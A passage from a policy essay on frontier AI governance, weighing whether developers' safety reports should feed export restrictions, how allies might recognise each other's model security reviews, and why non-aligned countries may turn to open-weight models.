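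A government that learns of a dangerous ability should arguably be free to act on it, whatever the source. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its new model can disable power grids, and the company is about to sell access abroad. A rule that kept this information from BIS would protect the developer's candour but put everyone connected to a grid at risk. It would also leave trade officials relying on intelligence reports and rumours when another part of the Commerce Department had better evidence.

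Some security experts want closer links between intelligence agencies and AI developers. *After Mythos*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the National Security Agency extend its voluntary industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres to help detect threats. It also calls for better intelligence on how adversaries develop and use frontier AI, because IAPS estimates that China's AI sector is seven to eight months behind the American frontier and expects adversaries to match Mythos eventually. IAPS does not argue against separating safety reporting from trade restrictions, but agencies working this closely with developers would learn about their models.

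This argument is enough to reject a complete ban on sharing, but it does not justify letting officials impose a restriction based on a safety report alone. Officials can be free to act on a danger and still be required to test the claim, explain what a restriction would achieve, and apply the same standard to similar models. The last requirement matters most for disclosure, because a company would no longer single itself out by reporting if its report led officials to test every comparable model.

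Protecting the company that reports a test result would not prevent poor inferences in chip policy, because the restriction falls on a different company. For example, when Anthropic cites tests of DeepSeek's models to argue for chip controls, it discloses the result but does not face the restriction. Only a duty to justify every step of the argument, from a model's dangerous ability to the usefulness of the restriction, would help.

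### What importing countries would want

After the June shutdown, allied governments would want warning, a published standard, and continued access for hospitals, banks and security teams while officials investigate. They would also want to see the evidence, because a model too dangerous for a British company to use may be a threat to Britain itself.

Rasser proposes a path to mutual recognition, in which allies accept each other's security reviews. A British company might then keep its access to an American model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested. AISI is already working towards shared methods. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements itself. But an ally cannot recognise a classified American test that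 it has never seen. American export rules could also slow the exchange of the underlying biological results.

British politicians are also considering powers of their own. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems and protection for whistleblowers. Filling these gaps would make Britain less dependent on what the US government chose to share, but developers would have another government to consider before publishing a bad result.

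Countries outside the main alliances have less reason to expect recognition. They would gain more from conditions that any buyer could meet, such as security checks and limits on resale, and from a way to appeal. Without these, a company in Brazil or Indonesia has good reason to choose a Chinese model with published weights, even if it is weaker and has poorer safeguards, because no government can switch off a copy the company already has.
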